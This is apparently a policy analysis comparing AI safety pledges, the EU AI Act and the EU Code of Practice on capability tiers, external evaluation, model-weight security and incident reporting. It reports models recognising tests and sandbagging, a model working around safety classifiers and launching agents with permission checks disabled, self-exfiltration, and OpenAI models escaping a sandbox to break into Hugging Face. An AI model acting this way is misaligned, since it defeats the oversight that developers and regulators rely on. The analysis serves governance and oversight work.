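A signatory of the Code has to consult its Framework. Suppose the company uses two tiers like Anthropic's. A CB-1 model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model can replace the rare experts whose shortage holds back the development of new weapons. The record-setting model is in CB-1, so the company may release it if it has the safeguards the Framework requires for that tier and they withstand attack. But if the model's score is close to CB-2, the safety margin may put it in that tier. If the company has no safeguards strong enough for CB-2, it cannot proceed.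 It could perhaps offer the model only to vetted laboratories, provided this made the risk acceptable.

Anthropic has assessed models that came close to this line. It treated Claude Mythos 5 as CB-1 and judged that it did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and gave the public version, Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. The Code requires a margin when it is uncertain whether a model is below a tier, but leaves the size of that margin to the company's judgement.

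A high rating does not by itself block a release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and "Critical" for cybersecurity, and launched it on 17 November. The biology rating was not the highest possible, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for High and Critical biological capability. If nothing on OpenAI's scale is above Critical, the company needs to add a tier for cyber offence, because the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached.

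Companies can also hold a model back when no rule requires it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The decision went well beyond pledge 1. The Code would have required a similar decision from a signatory that found the risk of general release unacceptable.

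### What external testing looks like in 2026

The biological testing of GPT-6.2 Astra is a well-documented example of outside testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the model that OpenAI supplied to SecureBio, an evaluator that specialises in biological misuse. The versions had the same weights but different safeguards, and one unreleased version had no biological safeguards. An early version scored about 61% on a test of virology knowledge, compared with a baseline of 21.6% for human experts. Its score was only about three points higher than that of OpenAI's previous flagship.

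OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate classifiers that block them. SecureBio's more important finding came from testing a version without the classifiers. When asked to help evade the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA, this version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

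Versions with the full safeguards had refused all these requests throughout, so the flaw would not have immediately let ordinary users get the model's help. But attackers can sometimes get past classifiers, and a developer may disable them for trusted customers, leaving only the model's own refusals. The weakness therefore mattered, and the developer fixed it before launch after an outside tester found it.

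SecureBio received access on 26 October and updated launch candidates on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The testers had 15 weekdays in total, compared with the Code's example of 20, and had the launch candidates for only the last six.

Government testers also use versions with safeguards removed. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards and had both models attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded. This shows what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards, but it is little evidence of which requests the public version would refuse. The Code needs both kinds of evidence, because a company cannot tell how much depends on its safeguards until it knows what the model can do without them.

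Most testing still happens inside the companies. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. It also used outside evaluators under the compliance framework it wrote for the Code and for California's law on frontier AI, and it says their input contributes to its risk findings and launch decisions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tested how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, and its results agreed with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research, which look for behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

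The companies' own policies promise less external evaluation than the Code requires. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies as providing for it "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". This wording is close to the Act's. All three companies have signed the Code (Google DeepMind through Google), so in Europe they can skip external evaluation only if one of the Code's two exceptions applies.

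### Too little time and access

Outside evaluators have often had only days to test a model, although the Code suggests weeks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators had about one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to try known attacks and run existing benchmarks, but rarely enough to design new tests, fix the faults in them or repeat failed runs, so evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

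The depth of access matters as much. The same paper distinguishes three levels:

- With **black-box** access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought. This is the usual arrangement.
- With **grey-box** access, they can also see some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and fine-tune the model on their own data.
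- With **white-box** access, they can examine and alter the model's internal calculations directly.

The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which it defines as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The paper matches these three standards to the three levels of access, so black-box access would be enough for a minor update or a model with low systemic risk. The researchers proposed this matching themselves, but the Code's first recital gives it some support. The recital recognises that appropriate measures will often have to reach at least the state of the art, so a signatory that offers only black-box access to a major new model is taking a legal risk.

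Developers have reasons to be careful with evaluators, who could leak trade secrets, work out a model's architecture from its word probabilities, or misuse a version without safeguards. Supervising them also takes staff time, and a long test can delay a release. The paper argues that other industries already handle such problems with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a single liaison officer. Evaluators can also do some grey-box and white-box work through a controlled interface, without holding the weights. These measures address leaks well but do less about delay, especially as the model may change during a 20-day test. OpenAI's practice of sending SecureBio an updated version partway through partly solves this, but it leaves less time to test the version that matters most.

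### Whether the testers are independent

Evaluators depend on developers for access to the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this may put them under implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could lose them future work. The Code's ban on retaliation protects only evaluators who have access after release, and it does not oblige a company to invite a critical tester back. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Huo (2026) describes continuing doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

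The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar developers from owning or governing the organisations that test their models, or from doing other significant business with them. It would also prohibit payment that depends on the findings and let evaluators keep full editorial control. These conditions are more precise than the Code, which rules out "financial dependence" without specifying whether a fee creates it. A fee from one of many clients probably does not, but the answer is much less clear for a small non-profit that earns most of its income from two laboratories.

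### Models that recognise tests

A test reveals little if the model detects it and changes its behaviour. The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming, and signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have reflected awareness of being tested as well as good behaviour.

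A model can hide a behaviour from testers more easily than an ability. It has to give wrong answers on purpose to hide its knowledge of virology, and good elicitation may expose that, but it can hide a tendency to deceive just by behaving well while someone is watching.

Developers have tried several remedies. OpenAI built tests that simulate its own staff's coding traffic, which should make the tests look more like ordinary work. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1's internal calculations. It also monitored Mythos 5.1 in use inside the company and found no sandbagging, but it did find that the model worked around safety classifiers or started other agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions.

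This is useful evidence because it comes from actual work. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, so a clean monitoring record is less reassuring than it would be for a less capable model.

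### Testing inside the company

Some evaluators now think it is a mistake to concentrate on testing finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the incident at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent and what staff do after an alarm, which nobody can judge by sending prompts to a model.

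The proposed remedy is an embedded evaluator, an outsider with roughly the access of an employee. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. The first case is good evidence that the method can work, but the second shows that it depends heavily on how much access the company grants.

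AI companies have again made voluntary promises ahead of binding rules. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord, which President Trump described as "morally binding", calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Like pledge 1, it relies on the companies to police themselves.

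Two of the signatories have since acted on the accord. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that these agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

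EU law does not create a right to any of this access. Appendix 3 of the Code requires outsiders to evaluate the model, but it does not cover the systems a company uses to monitor its own agents.

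## Cybersecurity and the protection of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so a theft largely undoes even a careful decision about release. The pledges, the Act and the Code all require some protection against theft, but only the Code describes the attackers a company must be able to stop.

### Why the weights are the asset to protect

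RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, focused on weights because they are the product of all the expensive work that goes into a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need the chips, data and know-how required to train such a model. They need only its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

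Weights are also easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but the weights of a large model are an enormous file that few employees need to read directly. The follower, the invented model with 200 billion parameters, has weights that fill 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the connection out of its servers were limited to 10 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 15 months to copy them, compared with less than five days at one megabyte a second.

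A company cannot take back stolen weights. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, warns that a thief could strip a model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a thief would also escape the legal and commercial pressures that make developers careful.

That report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. The two findings are compatible if a leak doesn't count as a theft. Neither gives much assurance about state espionage, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

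### Pledges 3 and 4

In pledge 3, the companies promised to treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as "core intellectual property". The White House text requires them to limit access to people who need it for their jobs, run a "robust insider threat detection program", and store and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". On the natural reading, the weights of a model that anyone can use through a website still count as unreleased, because users never receive them.

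The insider-threat programme must be consistent with the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. Because this standard is relative, a company that protects its trade secrets poorly could protect its weights equally poorly and still keep that part of the pledge. The pledge also doesn't specify how capable an attacker the secure environment must withstand.

The frontier clause limited the July commitments to models more powerful than the existing frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The promise to protect model weights therefore didn't cover the best models the companies were selling on the day of the announcement, although they had strong commercial reasons to protect those weights anyway.

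Pledge 4 is based on the assumption that weaknesses will survive red-teaming. The companies promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who responsibly disclose them, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes. The weaknesses include "unsafe behaviors" as well as software flaws, so someone who reports a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon could earn a reward. The pledge sets no minimum reward and no deadline for fixing reported weaknesses.

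### What the Act adds

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act (*Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*) requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, meaning the buildings and machines that hold it. The White House pledge covers that infrastructure only by implication. The article doesn't mention weights or identify the attackers.

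Recital 115 adds that providers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, cyberattacks and attempts to get round safety measures. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets with digital and physical access controls, and protecting the model throughout its lifecycle where appropriate. The recital doesn't set a required level of protection either, so a company could follow all of this and still not know whether its protection was adequate.

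### The attacker in the Code

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, a signatory must protect its model well enough to make the systemic risk from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. The signatory first writes a Security Goal, which names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The goal must also take account of the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models.

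The European Commission text defines the outside attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

This definition closely follows a scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report, which sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC):

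| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
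| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

Each class of attacker has a matching security level. A company at security level 3 (SL3), for example, can protect its weights against an OC3 attack. To work out what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, it scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, then used the scores to assign defences to levels. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company moving beyond SL3 therefore needs some new defences as well as more of those it already has.

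The Code's attacker matches RAND's OC3 category, except that the Code gives amounts in euros instead of dollars. RAND also includes insiders in OC3. The Code puts them in a separate category, but a Security Goal must cover both categories, so the minimum goal corresponds to RAND's SL3. Earlier drafts of the Code named security levels. The final version does not, but a signatory must explain in its Model Report how far its measures align with guidance such as RAND's.

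The Code and RAND's SL3 describe a similar attacker, but the Code doesn't adopt RAND's full list of SL3 defences. Meeting either definition doesn't guarantee that the weights are safe. RAND scores the feasibility of a single operation and warns that the chance of a successful attack rises with the number of attempts. If 20 groups each independently try an operation with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The Code doesn't specify how many attempts a company should expect, or how often its defences have to hold.

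### The measures in Appendix 4

Appendix 4 begins with standard precautions, such as multi-factor authentication, email filtering and regular software updates. Its more specific measures protect the model weights. A signatory keeps a secure internal register of every device and location that stores the weights, and receives an alert if someone copies them to a device it doesn't manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security, and decrypts them only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory.

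Weights are hardest to protect while the model is running, because a processor normally needs them unencrypted. To protect them during this stage, the Code calls for confidential computing "as appropriate". The hardware keeps the weights in a sealed area that even the machine's administrator cannot read, and it produces cryptographic proof of which software is running inside. Signatories must also restrict physical access to data centres and inspect them regularly for unauthorised people and devices.

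A signatory also authorises only the people and programs that need access to the weights, and checks these authorisations at least every six months. It reviews the software interfaces to the weights for flaws and can limit how much data they send out, which is the defence in the 400-gigabyte example. Employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights undergo background checks.

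The Code's definition of insiders includes AI models that copy their own weights out of secure storage, which it calls self-exfiltration. Signatories must therefore run models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can access. They must also check training data for signs of tampering. If a model exfiltrates its weights, the signatory must report the breach to the AI Office, normally within five days.

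Signatories must then test whether these measures work by red-teaming their networks and buildings, testing the integrity of their staff, and using software that detects intrusions. The Code calls for independent external security reviews only where "internal expertise is inadequate", so a large company with a strong security team can argue that it doesn't need one. The rule for testing the model's dangerous capabilities is stricter because, apart from the two exceptions, a signatory needs outside evaluators however good its own staff are.

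Appendix 4 also includes bug bounties, but only "as appropriate" and for flaws in public-facing software. This covers less than pledge 4, which also includes rewards for finding unsafe behaviour. The Code does list bounties among its examples of ways to monitor a model after release, but a signatory could choose other methods.

### Substitutes and staging

Each item in Appendix 4 pairs a compulsory objective with a measure that achieves it. A signatory may replace the measure if another suits its organisation or computer systems better, but the replacement must achieve the same objective, and the signatory must justify it in its Model Report.

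Suppose a company trains on chips that don't support confidential computing. To prevent unauthorised access to the weights during use, it might instead put the chips on a network with no outside connection, require two people to approve every administrator session, and record everything the administrators do. The AI Office could accept this, or ask what would stop two administrators from colluding. Without such flexibility, the list of measures would soon go out of date. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell whether a signatory is secure by checking off the list, and have to judge the company's argument.

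Signatories may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. A model halfway through training may need less protection than the finished version. This gives companies some flexibility during development, but it is a poor justification for weak protection of a flagship model already in use.

### The exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly available weights, because stealing it would give nobody a dangerous new ability when a better model is free to download.

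The Code doesn't explain how to decide whether a model is "inferior" to the best open model. A model might be worse at programming and mathematics but better at virology, and its theft would then matter a great deal. Because the Code instructs signatories to interpret its provisions in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, the exemption should presumably apply only if the model is also inferior in the capabilities that make theft dangerous.

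The exemption also covers more models as open models improve. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its capability gap with the United States. If a Chinese developer published the weights of a model better than the follower, the follower's owner could drop the security measures in Commitment 6. The owner would still have to protect the model under the September pledge, because a competitor could profit from stealing it. Article 55(1)(d) has no exemption either, although "adequate" protection for such a model might require little.

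### A trade secret or a public danger

The exemption makes sense only because the Code and the pledge protect weights for different reasons.

| | Pledges 3 and 4 | Article 55(1)(d) | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for protection | Intellectual property and national security | Systemic risk | Systemic risk from theft, leaks and self-exfiltration |
| Attackers | Hackers and insiders, with no stated capability | Not stated | At least OC3-type outsiders, and insiders including AI models |
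| Level of protection | "Appropriately secure"; insider programme as for top trade secrets | "Adequate" | Enough to make the risk acceptable |
| Model weaker than an open one | Covered if in scope | Covered | Exempt |

A company that treats weights as a trade secret will spend up to what the secret is worth to it on protecting them. If a stolen model helps someone attack a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the harm, and the company doesn't count that harm when deciding how much to spend. The White House was aware of the problem, since its introduction to the pledges lists protecting national security as one purpose of the security commitments. But the detailed text of pledge 3 bases its standard on trade secrets. The Code's standard depends on the danger to others, so protection should increase with a model's capabilities even if its commercial value stays the same.

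Neither text covers ways to copy a model's abilities without accessing its weights. One such method is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies accuse six Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Encrypting the weights does not prevent distillation, because the competitor only needs access as a user.

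The protection of research ideas is another gap. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal them and notes that some ideas can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Recital 115 mentions algorithms, but the specific protections in Appendix 4 are for parameters. The general measures, such as access controls and email filtering, help protect both.

### How secure the leading developers are

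In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to two people familiar with the matter, the assessments found that both companies are at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that they are "not even fully" at that level.

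Anthropic disputed the report's description of the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report. An outside assessment can easily miss defences a company keeps secret, so the exact level is uncertain. But Anthropic's own account is not much more favourable. According to Faisal, the company conceded in its August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could stop such attackers.

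Both companies have signed the Code, whose minimum corresponds to SL3. A rating just below that level doesn't prove a breach, because RAND's list of defences differs from the one in Appendix 4 and signatories may use substitutes. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders is harder to reconcile with the Code, which gives senior managers and senior researchers as examples of insiders that a Security Goal must cover. Anthropic may still meet the minimum if "sophisticated" means people recruited and equipped by a foreign intelligence service, but it probably doesn't if the term includes a senior researcher acting alone.

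The incidents of summer 2026 tested a different part of the Code, its measures against threats from a company's own models. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that Hugging Face announced an attack on its systems on 16 July, days before OpenAI revealed that its own models had been involved. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents involving its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment run by another company, and calls the incidents partly "a failure of operational security".

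The companies did not report any stolen weights in these incidents. Still, a model has to escape its sandbox before it can take its weights anywhere, and the Code lists sandboxing as the defence against self-exfiltration. Anthropic evidently sees the connection, since its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by models inside the company. Pledge 3 was written with human insiders in mind, and a company could satisfy it without a sandbox.

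### Whether the minimum is high enough

The Code's minimum is better suited to stopping a criminal gang than the attackers these companies now worry about. A state that assigned 100 people and $10 million to stealing a model would be in OC4, one class above the gang. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations of that size a year.

A second problem is that AI is making hacking easier. The Code measures attackers' ability by what ten professionals can do, and AI can now do some of that work, as the AI Security Institute's tests of two OpenAI models showed. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others warned in an open letter that AI-enabled attacks could soon put hospitals and technology firms at risk, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Because the Code describes a level of ability, a company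 that can stop ten professionals can also stop three people whose tools make them equally effective. But many more groups will reach that level, and ten professionals with AI tools will be able to do more than the Code's definition assumes.

There is some evidence on the other side. Defenders have the same tools as attackers and can use them on their own systems first. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found that none of the misuse it describes between December 2025 and August 2026 involved the company's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, except for one case of distillation. The report covers only cases that Anthropic caught and chose to publish, and only its own models.

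Reaching a higher security level would be slow and expensive. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on American specifications for rooms that hold classified information and for shielding against electromagnetic leaks. Most AI companies were not built to work that way, and they also have to keep their models online for customers.

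Under the Code, a signatory that expects stronger attackers must go beyond the minimum. Former US security officials have publicly named China as a threat to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic discusses state attackers in its risk report, so it is difficult to see how either company could leave states out of "other expected threat actors". If they include states, their Security Goal is one that, according to Anthropic, no frontier developer can meet. To keep developing or using its model under Measure 4.2, such a company has to convince the AI Office that the risk would be acceptable even if a foreign government could steal the model.

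## Reporting serious incidents

The pledges do not oblige a company to tell anyone when one of its models causes harm. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the Code gives them between two and 15 days for a first report.

### Pledge 2 and the Frontier Model Forum

The word "incident" does not appear in the White House text of July 2023. The nearest commitment is pledge 2. In its heading, the companies promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards. The detailed wording is weaker. The companies commit to establishing or joining a forum that develops shared safety standards and "can facilitate" the sharing of information on new capabilities and threats, and to engaging with governments "as appropriate". A company that joined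 a forum and worked on its standards could arguably keep the pledge without ever telling anyone about an attack on its own model.

The leading companies chose the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they launched in July 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other ten companies that made the pledges are not members, though the pledge allows them to use a different forum.

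The Forum took 20 months to set up formal sharing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its members' experts and lawyers spent about a year defining what they would share. All the members signed the agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting training data;
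- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons, offensive hacking and autonomous action.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. This is probably useful, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. But the update describes the exchanges only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies share or how soon.

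The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary information sharing from incident reporting. In a May 2026 issue brief, it says voluntary sharing can happen before any harm, for example when a developer briefs an agency on preliminary red-teaming results (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). In a set of slides, the Forum describes incident reporting as "uni-directional", typically from industry to an authority, and due within a defined window after the event. By these definitions, pledge 2 covers only information sharing.

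### The Act's definition of a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c), as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires a provider to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The provider must report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The article does not specify a number of days for reporting.

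Article 3(49), which the law firm alert DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
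- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, but Article 55 puts the reporting duty on companies that provide models. If a software firm builds a medical advice service on another company's model and the service gives a patient fatal advice, the system that malfunctioned belongs to the software firm. The model's provider may not know the service exists.

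Recital 115 of the EU's AI Act calls on the provider to report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". On that reading, the provider in the example has to report the death if its model caused the advice. The recital also mentions development, so it supports a duty to report accidents that happen before release, although a recital cannot create such a duty.

The mismatch matters little when a model acts through software and tools, because together they form an AI system. It matters more when someone steals a model's weights, because that can happen without any AI system malfunctioning.

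### The Code's deadlines

Commitment 9 of the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods. The European Commission text sets them according to the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report | Listed in Article 3(49) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and exfiltration of weights | 5 days | No |
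| A death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

The period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The signatory has to report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The Code does not specify whether such a suspicion starts the period. It probably should, because otherwise a company could postpone the deadline by investigating slowly. All the deadlines allow for "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

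The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't yet know one of these, it notes the gap and reports anyway. The root cause analysis can follow.

Until the incident is resolved, the signatory sends an update at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keeps its records for at least five years. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The signatory therefore makes the first judgement about when an incident is resolved.

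Signatories also have to look for incidents. A developer can see what its model wrote to a user but not what the user did next, so it may first learn of a death from the news. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, and companies that build on the model, how to report problems to the signatory or directly to the authorities.

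Companies may hesitate to report evidence that could later be used against them. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, compares this with the EU's rules on notifying data breaches but says the principle may not hold in practice. The reports are confidential under Article 55(3), so the public may never learn that a company filed one.

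The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes it as a means of showing compliance with Article 55(1)(c), with fields that follow Commitment 9. act legal points out that the form has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, although the Code requires all three.

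### Whether a cyberattack is enough

The five-day category appears to go beyond the Act. A cyberattack can cause one of the harms in Article 3(49), for instance if it shuts down a hospital's network and a patient dies. But suppose a model breaks into a retailer's servers and copies some business plans without damaging anything. No one is hurt, no critical infrastructure stops working, and it is doubtful that copying a document counts as serious harm to property. If the model had copied customers' personal data instead, the customers could at least point to data protection, which EU law treats as a fundamental right.

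Exfiltration of weights is harder to fit into the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Code's glossary counts unauthorised access to weights in secure storage as exfiltration, even if nobody takes a copy. The provider could meet the Act's definition by calling this harm to its own property. That would be a strange basis for the duty to report, since the AI Office cares about a theft mainly because of what the thief could do to other people.

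A signatory that wanted to report less could point to the glossary, which gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. The Act defines "serious incident" by listing specific harms. On this reading, the five-day rule applies only to breaches that also cause one of those harms. A cyberattack that seriously damaged property, for example, would have to be reported within five days instead of 15.

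The broader reading is more convincing for signatories. Measure 9.3 explicitly includes a model exfiltrating its own weights, which would rarely cause any of the four harms straight away. The broader reading also fits the Code's aim of reducing systemic risk, because a report made only after someone has misused a stolen model comes too late to prevent the harm. However, the Code is voluntary and cannot add to the duties in the Act. A company that has not signed it can rely on Article 3(49) alone, and may have no duty to report a break-in that causes none of the four harms.

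### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a model helps a user plan an attack on a water treatment plant, but the police arrest the user the day before the attack, neither Article 55(1)(c) nor Commitment 9 requires a report, because nobody has been harmed.

The Code does mention near misses elsewhere. If a serious incident occurs later, the signatory has to report any connected patterns it found while monitoring the model, including data on near misses. Under Measure 1.3, a near miss can also be a reason for the signatory to reassess its Framework. But the AI Office may learn about the near miss at the water plant only if a serious incident follows.

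The Commission's original proposal for the Act, from April 2021, defined a serious incident more broadly, as one that leads, "might have led or might lead" to a listed harm, though the duty then applied only to high-risk AI systems. The final definition omits the quoted words. As a result, companies do not have to decide which of many alarming outputs might have led to a disaster, and the AI Office does not have to read reports on all of them. But the regulator also loses its best source of early warnings, since near misses are usually much more common than disasters.

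Pledge 2 covers more than the EU rules in only one respect. The Forum's members can share information about a new jailbreak or dangerous capability before it has hurt anybody, but they do so voluntarily and mostly with one another.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the public models it hosts, and was still checking whether the breach had affected partners' or customers' data. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know which AI model was behind it.

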